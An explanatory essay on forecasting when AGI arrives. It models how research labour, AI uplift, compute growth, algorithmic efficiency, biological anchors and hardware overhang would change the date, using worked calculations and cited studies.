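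Readers of AI papers now have many more to get through. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years (Avasthi, 2026). In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having different co-authors submit their papers.

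Much of the growth in submissions over those two years came from AI tools that make papers quicker to write. The number of researchers did not double, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the growth as an equal rise in research. If people spend the same amount of time reading, six times as many AI papers means each gets a sixth as much attention. The drop in attention affects public research more than work inside companies, where colleagues can test one another's ideas without publishing them.

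### How fast the leading companies are hiring

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that headcount at some leading AI companies has at least doubled every year. Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023, then to about 950 in less than a year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI planned to grow about 1.8-fold, from roughly 4,500 people to 8,000, by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

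Research staff have probably grown more slowly than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, if a company with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, hires another 1,000, of whom 250 are researchers, its headcount doubles but its research staff grows only 1.6-fold. With λ = 0.5, its flow of ideas grows 1.27-fold. Epoch AI's *AI companies* also warns that staff counts are meant to exclude part-time data contractors, and that companies differ in how much work they outsource.

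A researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's workforce but not to the field's. The move may still speed up progress if the researcher gets more compute or works on something better, but a forecast of when anyone builds AGI should count only the net gain. Fast growth also leaves companies with many inexperienced employees. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two-thirds of its people have been there for less than a year.

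### Ordinary developers and rare ones

A larger field can progress faster because it includes more exceptional people. Jones quotes William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Similarly, the economist Edmund Phelps said in 1968 that he wouldn't halve past populations, because he feared losing Mozart.

This works only if the field hasn't already found most of the exceptional people. Suppose 20 people in the world could invent something as important as the transformer, and 18 of them already work in AI. Hiring another 10,000 developers can then add at most two more of them. Scholarships, visas or cheap computing might do more than a hiring boom, because they can bring in people who could not otherwise enter the field.

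The difference matters because a few ideas can account for most progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data produced nearly all the efficiency gain in large training runs between 2012 and 2023. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Thousands more engineers might have improved LSTMs faster without inventing a replacement.

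Ordinary developers still make central advances more likely by building the software and datasets that researchers use and by freeing researchers' time. If an exceptional researcher spends half the week on engineering and a new colleague takes over that work, the researcher's time for new ideas doubles. The benefit is much smaller if someone else already does most of the routine work.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that "talent density beats talent mass". Contrary Research reports that the company slowed its hiring to maintain quality after it reached 950 people. Amodei's remark is weak evidence on its own, since a company has reasons to praise its staff, but he would have had little reason to slow hiring if he thought that more people would help as much as better ones.

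### Ten researchers or one working ten times faster

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two ways to increase research labour. Serial acceleration makes existing staff work faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. Parallel acceleration adds people with similar skills and knowledge. Redwood Research considers a parallel increase much less useful than a serial one of the same size.

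One researcher who works ten times faster can add more than ten ordinary researchers, mainly because research has to happen in order. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes an ordinary researcher a week and depends on the result of the step before. The fast researcher finishes in one week. Ten ordinary researchers still need ten weeks if they can't divide the steps, or 5.5 weeks if they can split half of the work in each step equally. The fast researcher also has nobody to train or keep informed.

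With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce ideas 3.2 times as fast. If everyone worked ten times faster and their experiments kept up, ideas would come ten times as fast. A company would need 100 times as many researchers to match that by hiring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research tenfold. In practice, experiments often don't keep up, because even a fast researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

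Ten people know about more subjects than one person does, notice one another's mistakes and can pursue ten different ideas at once. If nobody knows which approach will work, ten independent attempts may be worth more than similar attempts made in quick succession by one person.

AI can provide both kinds of labour. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent adds parallel labour, while faster chips can make each copy finish sooner. Copies can read a project's documents in minutes, which reduces the time needed to train newcomers. But copies of one model are probably more likely than different people to try the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues add that if agents lack the judgement to do some parts of research, progress could still be limited by how fast people do those parts, and running more agents would then help less and less.

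Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, but that doesn't mean research labour is doubling every month. Labour uplift expresses AI's help as an equivalent increase in how fast people work, so a forecaster can't substitute the number of agents or the amount spent on them. If agents add the work of nine ordinary researchers for every human one, labour increases tenfold, which is worth an uplift of about 3.2 with λ = 0.5. With the same λ, Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift at Anthropic would be equivalent to a research staff 6.25 times as large.

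## Combine the inputs into a change of date

A forecaster who states every assumption can turn growth in compute and algorithms into a date with a single division. This example uses plausible growth rates for the next few years and an invented figure for how far away AGI is.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute | Invented |
| Training compute | Grows 3-fold a year | Between the growth in chip sales and in Anthropic's compute spending |
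| Algorithmic efficiency | Grows 4-fold a year | Near the low end of the central estimates for leading models |
| Steady rates | Both rates hold until AGI arrives | Simplification |
| Independence | A change in one rate doesn't affect the other | Simplification, dropped below |

Effective compute grows 12-fold a year (3 × 4), so the 1,000-fold increase required for AGI takes ln(1,000)/ln(12), or 2.8 years.

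If training compute stopped growing today, better algorithms would have to supply the whole factor of 1,000, which would take 5.0 years at fourfold a year. If compute kept growing but algorithmic growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, AGI would take 3.9 years. By this arithmetic, the halt in compute growth would delay AGI by a little over two years, and the slower algorithmic progress would delay it by 13 months.

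### What a halt in compute does to algorithms

The five-year figure is too optimistic, because the independence assumption fails when researchers get no extra compute for experiments.

Economists often combine two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas form. For AI research, it is

research effort = L^a × E^(1−a)

L is research labour, E is experimental compute, and a is the elasticity of research effort to labour. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the effort. Redwood Research uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses an exponent of about two-thirds for compute, which leaves about a third for labour.

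Jones's research equation then relates research effort to improvement in algorithms, and its exponent φ sets how quickly discoveries get harder. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that the number of researchers and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year. At those rates, efficiency grows fourfold a year if φ is about 0.2.

Suppose labour and compute each have an exponent of 0.5, and experimental compute stops growing while labour still triples every year. Efficiency then rises 3.1-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third, and the yearly gain gradually falls towards twofold. A 1,000-fold gain takes 8.7 years instead of 5. It may take even longer, because some of the measured gains may appear only in larger training runs.

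Whitfill and colleagues link AI's time horizon to compute. Their main model leaves out labour, but they add it in an appendix, using 1.6-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff. With labour included, halving the growth rate of compute slows the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They give labour an exponent of 0.67, although Ho and Whitfill, whom they cite, give that exponent to compute. Swapping the exponents barely changes the result.

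Their forecasts also show that a slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because AI reaches the near ones while compute is still growing fast. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The seven-year delay above is for 80 percent reliability, which is harder to reach. A forecaster with a demanding definition of AGI should therefore expect a longer delay from the same slowdown.

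### Ten times the labour with the same compute

Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as fast while experimental compute grows as it would have anyway. A Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.5 on labour and compute then gives a research speed-up of √10, or about 3.2. More labour always speeds up research in this function, but each doubling of labour raises research speed by only 41 percent.

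At the other extreme, the scarcer input alone determines the rate of progress, so ten times the labour adds nothing if researchers already have more ideas than they have compute to test. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said experiments were already waiting for compute.

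A more general formula covers the cases in between:

research effort = [0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as it approaches zero, the scarcer input alone determines the rate of progress. Whenever σ is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however much labour is added.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | From 100 times | Maximum |
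|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows are close together at ten times the labour, so Cobb-Douglas is a good approximation for forecasts a year or two ahead if σ is above 0.7. The choice of production function matters far more for a forecast in which AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold.

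*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses which row is right. Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought objects that such studies cover companies whose ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers rather than faster or smarter ones. Researchers with plenty of time could also run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. Factories have no equivalent of this. Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

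Forethought adds that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. This may not help if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, because they grow as those runs do. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

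Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so a 3.2-fold speed-up may not bring AGI forward from 2.8 years to 1.3, as it seems to in the worked forecast. With φ at 0.2, a single tenfold jump in labour brings AGI in 2.2 years under Cobb-Douglas and 2.5 years with an elasticity of 0.5, but has no effect if experiments are a strict bottleneck. The uplift has to keep growing to save more time than that.

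### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for AI research from what companies buy. A company minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute and the company responds with 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

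The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from financial statements, and job advertisements and salary websites filled most of the gaps.

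In the first version of the model, the two inputs are labour and research compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, ten times the labour would make research 4.6 times as fast.

The second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as the price of compute fell. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

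Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited earlier that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs suggests a very different ratio. A wrong but constant ratio would do little harm, but they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

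With the ratio fixed, the second version mostly tests whether companies' headcounts followed relative prices, after accounting for the size of training runs. If headcounts didn't respond to prices, the estimate would be zero whether or not labour could replace experiments. The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

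Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. An easier method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Until a company publishes such data, Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable middle case, but a forecaster should also calculate the date assuming compute is a bottleneck.

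### From faster progress back to labour

The calculation can also start from a measured acceleration and work backwards to the labour uplift that would explain it. Cotra did this using the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's capabilities had recently been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Cotra assumes that AI sped up the search for better algorithms but not the growth of training compute. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress and compute one-third, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. She allows for a range of 2 to 3. She also assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so the required uplift is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9.

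That is enough to double the pace at first, but as discoveries get harder, the uplift has to grow to maintain that pace. Cotra's rough guess for the uplift by November 2026 is 10. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

To vary her assumptions, let P be the factor by which overall progress speeds up and s the share of progress that algorithms normally supply. Algorithms must then improve 1 + (P − 1)/s times as fast, which requires multiplying labour by that number raised to the power 1/a. The table starts from Redwood Research's values (s = 2/3 and a = 0.55) and changes one assumption at a time. The two rows with a lower elasticity of substitution use the general formula with equal weights.

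| Assumption | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's values | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Algorithms supply half of progress | 3 | 7.4 |
| Overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| Experimental compute rises above trend as much as labour | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.71 | 2.5 | 11 |
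| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 2.5 | impossible |

The labour exponent has the largest effect among the cases with a finite answer, and it is one of the least certain inputs. Redwood Research reports that in another model, from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8.

The last row shows how a measured acceleration can test the bottleneck theory. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If progress really doubled and extra experimental compute didn't cause it, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5.

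Extra compute may have caused part of the acceleration, though. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Holding compute on its old trend, as Cotra does, would then overstate the uplift. If both inputs rose equally above their trends, an uplift of only 2.5 would be enough to double the pace of overall progress, and that is also Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers. Without the extra compute, the same uplift would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast.

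Cotra's increase from 4–9 to about 10 also depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. With the values in the worked forecast, keeping algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace would require the uplift to double about every two and a half months, so an uplift that started at 6 would have to exceed 30 after six months. If Cotra's figure of about 10 is right, either AI has been the main cause of the acceleration for only a short time, or discoveries are getting harder more slowly than the worked forecast assumes.

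### Where the requirement comes from

The least certain number in the worked forecast is the first one, the assumption that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate such a requirement in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Her draft report covers transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

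Cotra compared the compute needed to train transformative AI with several quantities from biology, called biological anchors. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10^41. She weighted each anchor and projected when developers could afford that much compute as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

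Her growth rates now look low. She expected better algorithms to halve the required compute every two to three years, but at a threefold improvement per year it halves in under eight months. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040. The lowest anchor was too low, since developers have trained models with several hundred times that much compute without reaching AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also argued that the compute AGI needs can't be known in advance, because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. He still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because a new idea could greatly reduce the requirement.

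Defenders of the report replied that Cotra hadn't assumed developers would build AI the way the anchors describe. She had spread her probability over a very wide range of requirements and estimated when a crude method would become affordable if nobody found a better one first. That answers the criticism that her estimate was falsely precise, but a wide range is useful only if the true figure probably lies inside it.

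The faster effective compute grows, the less uncertainty about the requirement affects the date. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a requirement ten times higher delays AGI by only 11 months. In the worked forecast, AGI takes 1.9 years if it needs 100 times today's effective compute and 5.6 years if it needs a million times. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, but at that rate they are about 16 years apart. If growth slows, the same uncertainty covers many more years. And if AGI needs an idea that compute doesn't help anyone find, no compute requirement gives the right date.

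Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023, also for Open Philanthropy. In his compute-centred model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, including tasks in AI research and chip design, rather than crossing a single threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as an early formal model of how AI progress could take off. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, and that developers would close this gap in about three years. At the worked forecast's rate of 12-fold growth a year, closing it would take 3.7 years.

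Davidson's model takes both a requirement for AGI and the size of that gap as inputs, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it twice. Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* avoids much of the problem because its model starts when AI can already automate AI research. The model assumes that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. That estimate came partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation. A forecaster still needs another way to estimate when AI will be able to automate AI research.

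### Common errors

Many forecasters apply the speed-up of one activity to all AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a 1.6-fold speed-up for engineering and smaller figures for overall progress. Dividing the worked forecast's 2.8 years by the engineering figure gives 1.7 years, but dividing by the overall figures gives 2.3 to 2.4 years.

Growth that is "twice as fast" is also easy to miscalculate. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, so compute grows 144-fold a year, not 24-fold. AGI then arrives in 1.4 years, whereas using 24-fold would give 2.2 years.

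A one-off gain brings AGI forward less than a lasting change in the growth rate. If researchers find a way to halve the cost of training, and the forecast didn't already include it, AGI comes about three months earlier. If efficiency instead starts growing eightfold a year rather than fourfold, and the change is permanent, AGI comes seven months earlier. News reports seldom make clear which kind of gain they describe.

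The combined delay from separate causes can differ from the sum of their individual delays. In the worked forecast, halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale delays the forecast date by nine months, and halving the growth rate of algorithms delays it by 13. Doing both delays it by 33 months rather than 22, because when one input slows, more of the progress has to come from the other. If slower compute also slows algorithmic progress, a forecaster who adds a separate delay for algorithms may count part of the same delay twice.

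Some forecasts count the same chips twice, once to run AI researchers and once to run the experiments those researchers design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the first use and leaves the split between the two to future work. If a company moves half of its experimental compute to running AI agents, and the Cobb-Douglas exponents on labour and compute are both 0.5, the agents must double research labour to make up for the lost experiments.

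Finally, averaging the inputs can hide the most important uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks compute is equally likely to keep growing threefold a year or to stop growing. If they use the logarithmic midpoint, 1.7-fold a year, and leave algorithmic growth at fourfold, they get a date 3.6 years away. But AGI arrives in 2.8 years if compute keeps growing and in 8.7 if it stops, so the forecast should give both dates and the probability of each.

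## Check whether waiting or unused hardware could delay progress and then release it at once

Better hardware can give people a reason to wait, although in the worked forecast faster growth in computing power always brings AGI closer. A developer might put off a large computation because next year's machines will do it faster. Hardware might also improve for years while nobody knows how to build AGI with it, until a new algorithm suddenly puts that capacity to use. In either case, a forecaster would see little progress for a while and then a lot in a short time.

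### When a later start finishes first

Suppose researchers can afford one computer and have a simulation that would take it five years to run. If they wait before buying, the same money gets them a faster machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates how long they should wait. The paper was written partly as a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

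They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine and the buyer waits s months, the job finishes after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Each month of waiting shortens the running time by a little under 4 percent. The first month of waiting saves more than two months on a 60-month job, but only about three weeks on a 20-month job. A month of waiting saves a month of running time when the job takes 18/ln(2) months, or about 26. A shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once, and a longer one finishes soonest if it starts when a new machine could run it in 26 months.

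The five-year job should therefore start after 1.8 years. It runs for about 2.2 years and finishes at about year 4, a year sooner than if the researchers had started immediately. Waiting too long loses this advantage. For example, someone who waits 25 months to start a 40-month job finishes no sooner than someone who starts at once.

The same formula gives the best wait for a five-year job at other rates of progress.

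| How fast hardware improves | Best wait | Job finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | none | 5.0 years |
| 1.33-fold a year | 1.2 years | 4.8 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| Doubling every year | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |

Faster hardware progress always lets a training run finish earlier, even when it delays the start. At very high rates of progress, the best waiting time gets shorter again because a much better machine arrives sooner. So if a developer postpones a large training run to use a coming chip, a forecaster shouldn't push back their AGI forecast for that reason alone. If hardware improves 1.33-fold a year, roughly the recent rate for leading AI supercomputers, waiting saves only three months on a five-year run.

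*Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will eventually fail. If hardware stopped improving just as the researchers began their 1.8-year wait, and they waited anyway, they would finish in year 6.8. Waiting gains them one year if progress continues and loses them 1.8 if it stops, so they should wait only if they are at least 64 percent sure that it will continue. In practice, they could limit the loss by starting as soon as they noticed the slowdown.

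### The longest training run worth doing

AI developers face a similar choice when they plan a training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline, and wants to put as much compute as possible into the model. An early start gives the run more time, and a late start gives it better chips. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the compute available by the deadline is proportional to

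e^(gS) × (T − S)

where S is the starting date and T is the deadline. This is largest when the run lasts exactly 1/g. For Moore's law, 1/g is the 26 months that Gottbrath and colleagues found. Sevilla and colleagues used a slower rate for graphics chips, a doubling every 2.46 years, which gives 3.6 years.

Progress in algorithms makes the best run much shorter, because a developer largely settles the training method at the start and can't use later improvements. The best estimate of this progress available in 2022, based on image recognition, was a 44-fold gain over seven years. Including it lowered the limit to 1.2 years. A growing budget is another reason to wait, and it lowers the limit further, to 6.5 months for a developer who can't add chips during the run and 10.2 months for one who can.

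Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, using yearly gains of threefold in algorithmic efficiency and 1.35-fold in price-performance. The limit is now 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the limit is 4.6 months.

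A low limit on the length of training runs is a sign of fast progress, since long runs are wasteful only when better methods and chips arrive quickly. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

### Why AI companies seldom wait

Unlike the researchers with the simulation, who want one answer and can buy one machine, an AI company trains many models and uses revenue from each to help pay for the next. It also has competitors close behind it. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that did nothing for 1.8 years while chips improved would have few customers left.

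A company that waited 1.8 years for better chips would also have learned nothing in the meantime. Price-performance that improves 1.33-fold a year makes chips 1.7 times better per dollar over that period. Algorithms that improve threefold a year become 7.2 times more efficient, mostly because developers run experiments and train models. The waiting company would have to copy those algorithmic gains from others, and its competitors keep many of their methods secret.

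New chips also arrive in steps, so postponing a run by three months often means using the same chip. And a company that buys chips today can use them for experiments or to serve customers after the run ends, so starting now doesn't use up their whole value.

The argument for waiting fails if everyone follows it. One research group can wait two years to buy chips without affecting the chip industry. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped buying, chip makers would lose much of the money that pays for new designs and factories, and the better chips would arrive later. Waiting for hardware can therefore explain the timing of particular training runs, but it isn't a good reason to expect AGI later.

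### Hardware overhang before and after AGI

Hardware can also go unused because nobody has the right algorithm for it, which creates a hardware overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the software could instead come first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used this distinction to connect when AGI arrives with how suddenly it arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap computers as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the main obstacle, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further progress will depend on how fast hardware improves.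 If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough, so whoever finds the right algorithm can run many copies at once, or run each copy much faster.

Suppose a developer has enough computing capacity today to run ten copies of an AGI. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the software arrives in eight years, the developer will be able to run about 15,000. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AGI would come either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that a late, gradual arrival was hard to argue for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014).

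With current methods, an early arrival would be less gradual than this argument implies, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Suppose a company spends 100 days training an AGI with 10^26 operations. Its chips then perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. If one copy needs 10^14 operations a second (an invented figure), the same chips can run about 116,000 copies as soon as training ends. The company would have this capacity even if it had used every chip it owned and built AGI as early as possible.

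That kind of overhang affects how much work AGI can do in its first months, but not when AGI arrives. An overhang before AGI can change the date, because a company with a better algorithm could train a much stronger model on its existing chips. If the company normally puts a tenth of its research compute into final training runs, it could make its next run at most ten times larger without buying chips. At the worked forecast's rate of growth, a tenfold increase is worth about 11 months of progress.

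AI researchers have already tapped unused hardware once, when they trained AlexNet on video-game graphics cards. But training compute then took years to surge, because developers had to buy more chips and learn to use many of them together. Today's leading companies already have huge data centres and the software to use them, so they could use a new algorithm within months. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be an example of this.

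### New chess programs on old computers

In chess, we can directly measure how much hardware went unused. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how small a computer could have beaten him with modern software.

Hippke measured how the rating of Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, fell as it had less compute for each move. The test used about 10,000 games between the full-speed version, slower versions and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at about 68 million instructions a second, which an ordinary 486 personal computer from 1994 could perform. The gap between old and new programs was at most equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

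Hippke's follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Over those eight years, a good home computer became only eight times as fast at running the program. Depending on the rating list, faster hardware accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the improvement, and better software for the rest. These results come from games of 30 seconds or less, so the balance could differ at tournament speed. Hippke first tried Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games, which gave no usable measurement.

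These experiments show that a large overhang can exist without anyone knowing it. In 1994 a desktop computer was powerful enough to play at Kasparov's level, but nobody had written a program that could do it. The overhang also ended gradually, not in a jump. Programmers found one improvement after another, and a factor of 32 over eight years is about 1.5-fold a year.

Stockfish's developers used newer computers to find its improvements. They test new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes many games and a great deal of compute. A 486 could have run the finished program, but programmers who had only 486s would have needed much longer to develop it. Similarly, running AGI could take much less hardware than discovering how to build it. A forecaster who learned that existing chips could run AGI would still not know when someone would write the software.

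The chess result doesn't transfer to every kind of program. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines. Some modern methods also need more memory than old computers can hold, so they can't run on those machines. If AGI needs chips with a feature that few existing ones have, the overhang will be smaller than a count of all the world's chips suggests.

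AI Impacts has also looked for overhangs in other technologies. A reader of its analysis suggested that many technologies wouldn't have one because their main obstacle is research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up when the research stops. AI is different if its main obstacle is compute, because compute keeps getting cheaper while AI research is on hold. A good precedent would therefore be a technology with a key part that kept improving for other customers. Electric cars come close, because manufacturers improved lithium-ion batteries for laptops and phones, and carmakers later put thousands of similar cells into a car. Electric cars still took more than a decade to reach a large share of sales.

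### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would create an overhang. If developers stopped for several years while chips improved, the first training runs after the pause could be much larger than any before them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a well-known version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he wrote that building AGI sooner would probably make later progress more gradual because less unused compute would have built up.

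The worked forecast assumes that training compute grows threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency fourfold. We can use it to estimate how large the jump might be if every developer stopped training new models for two years, starting now.

| What happens during the pause | Jump in effective compute when it ends | Time until AGI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both improve as usual | 144-fold | 2.8 years | none |
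| Chips grow as usual, research on algorithms stops | 9-fold | 3.9 years | 13 months |
| Chip budgets freeze, research on algorithms stops | 2.9-fold | 4.4 years | 19 months |
| No new chips and no research | none | 4.8 years | 24 months |

The third row uses the earlier example of a company whose stock of chips grows 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold after it freezes its budget. In the second row, the 24-month pause delays AGI by only 13 months, because the ninefold jump replaces 11 months of ordinary progress. A forecaster who expects a pause should therefore usually push their AGI forecast back by less than the length of the pause, and allow for unusually fast progress just after it ends.

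None of these pauses makes AGI arrive sooner. The researchers with the simulation benefited from waiting because they could buy only one machine. AI companies keep buying chips, so they can start now and still use better ones later.

Altman's argument is strongest if hardware improves at the same rate whatever AI companies do. But on a logarithmic scale, falling prices explain only about a third of the growth in the largest AI supercomputers. The rest came from higher spending, which companies can justify only if they expect to sell better models. A pause would weaken that expectation and slow the growth in hardware. Building sooner has sped up that growth, since the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led companies to buy far more chips. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production.

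However, a pause on training wouldn't remove all demand for chips, because companies would still need them to run existing models for customers. They could later move those chips to training. The second and third rows are therefore more realistic than the last, unless governments also restrict chip production.

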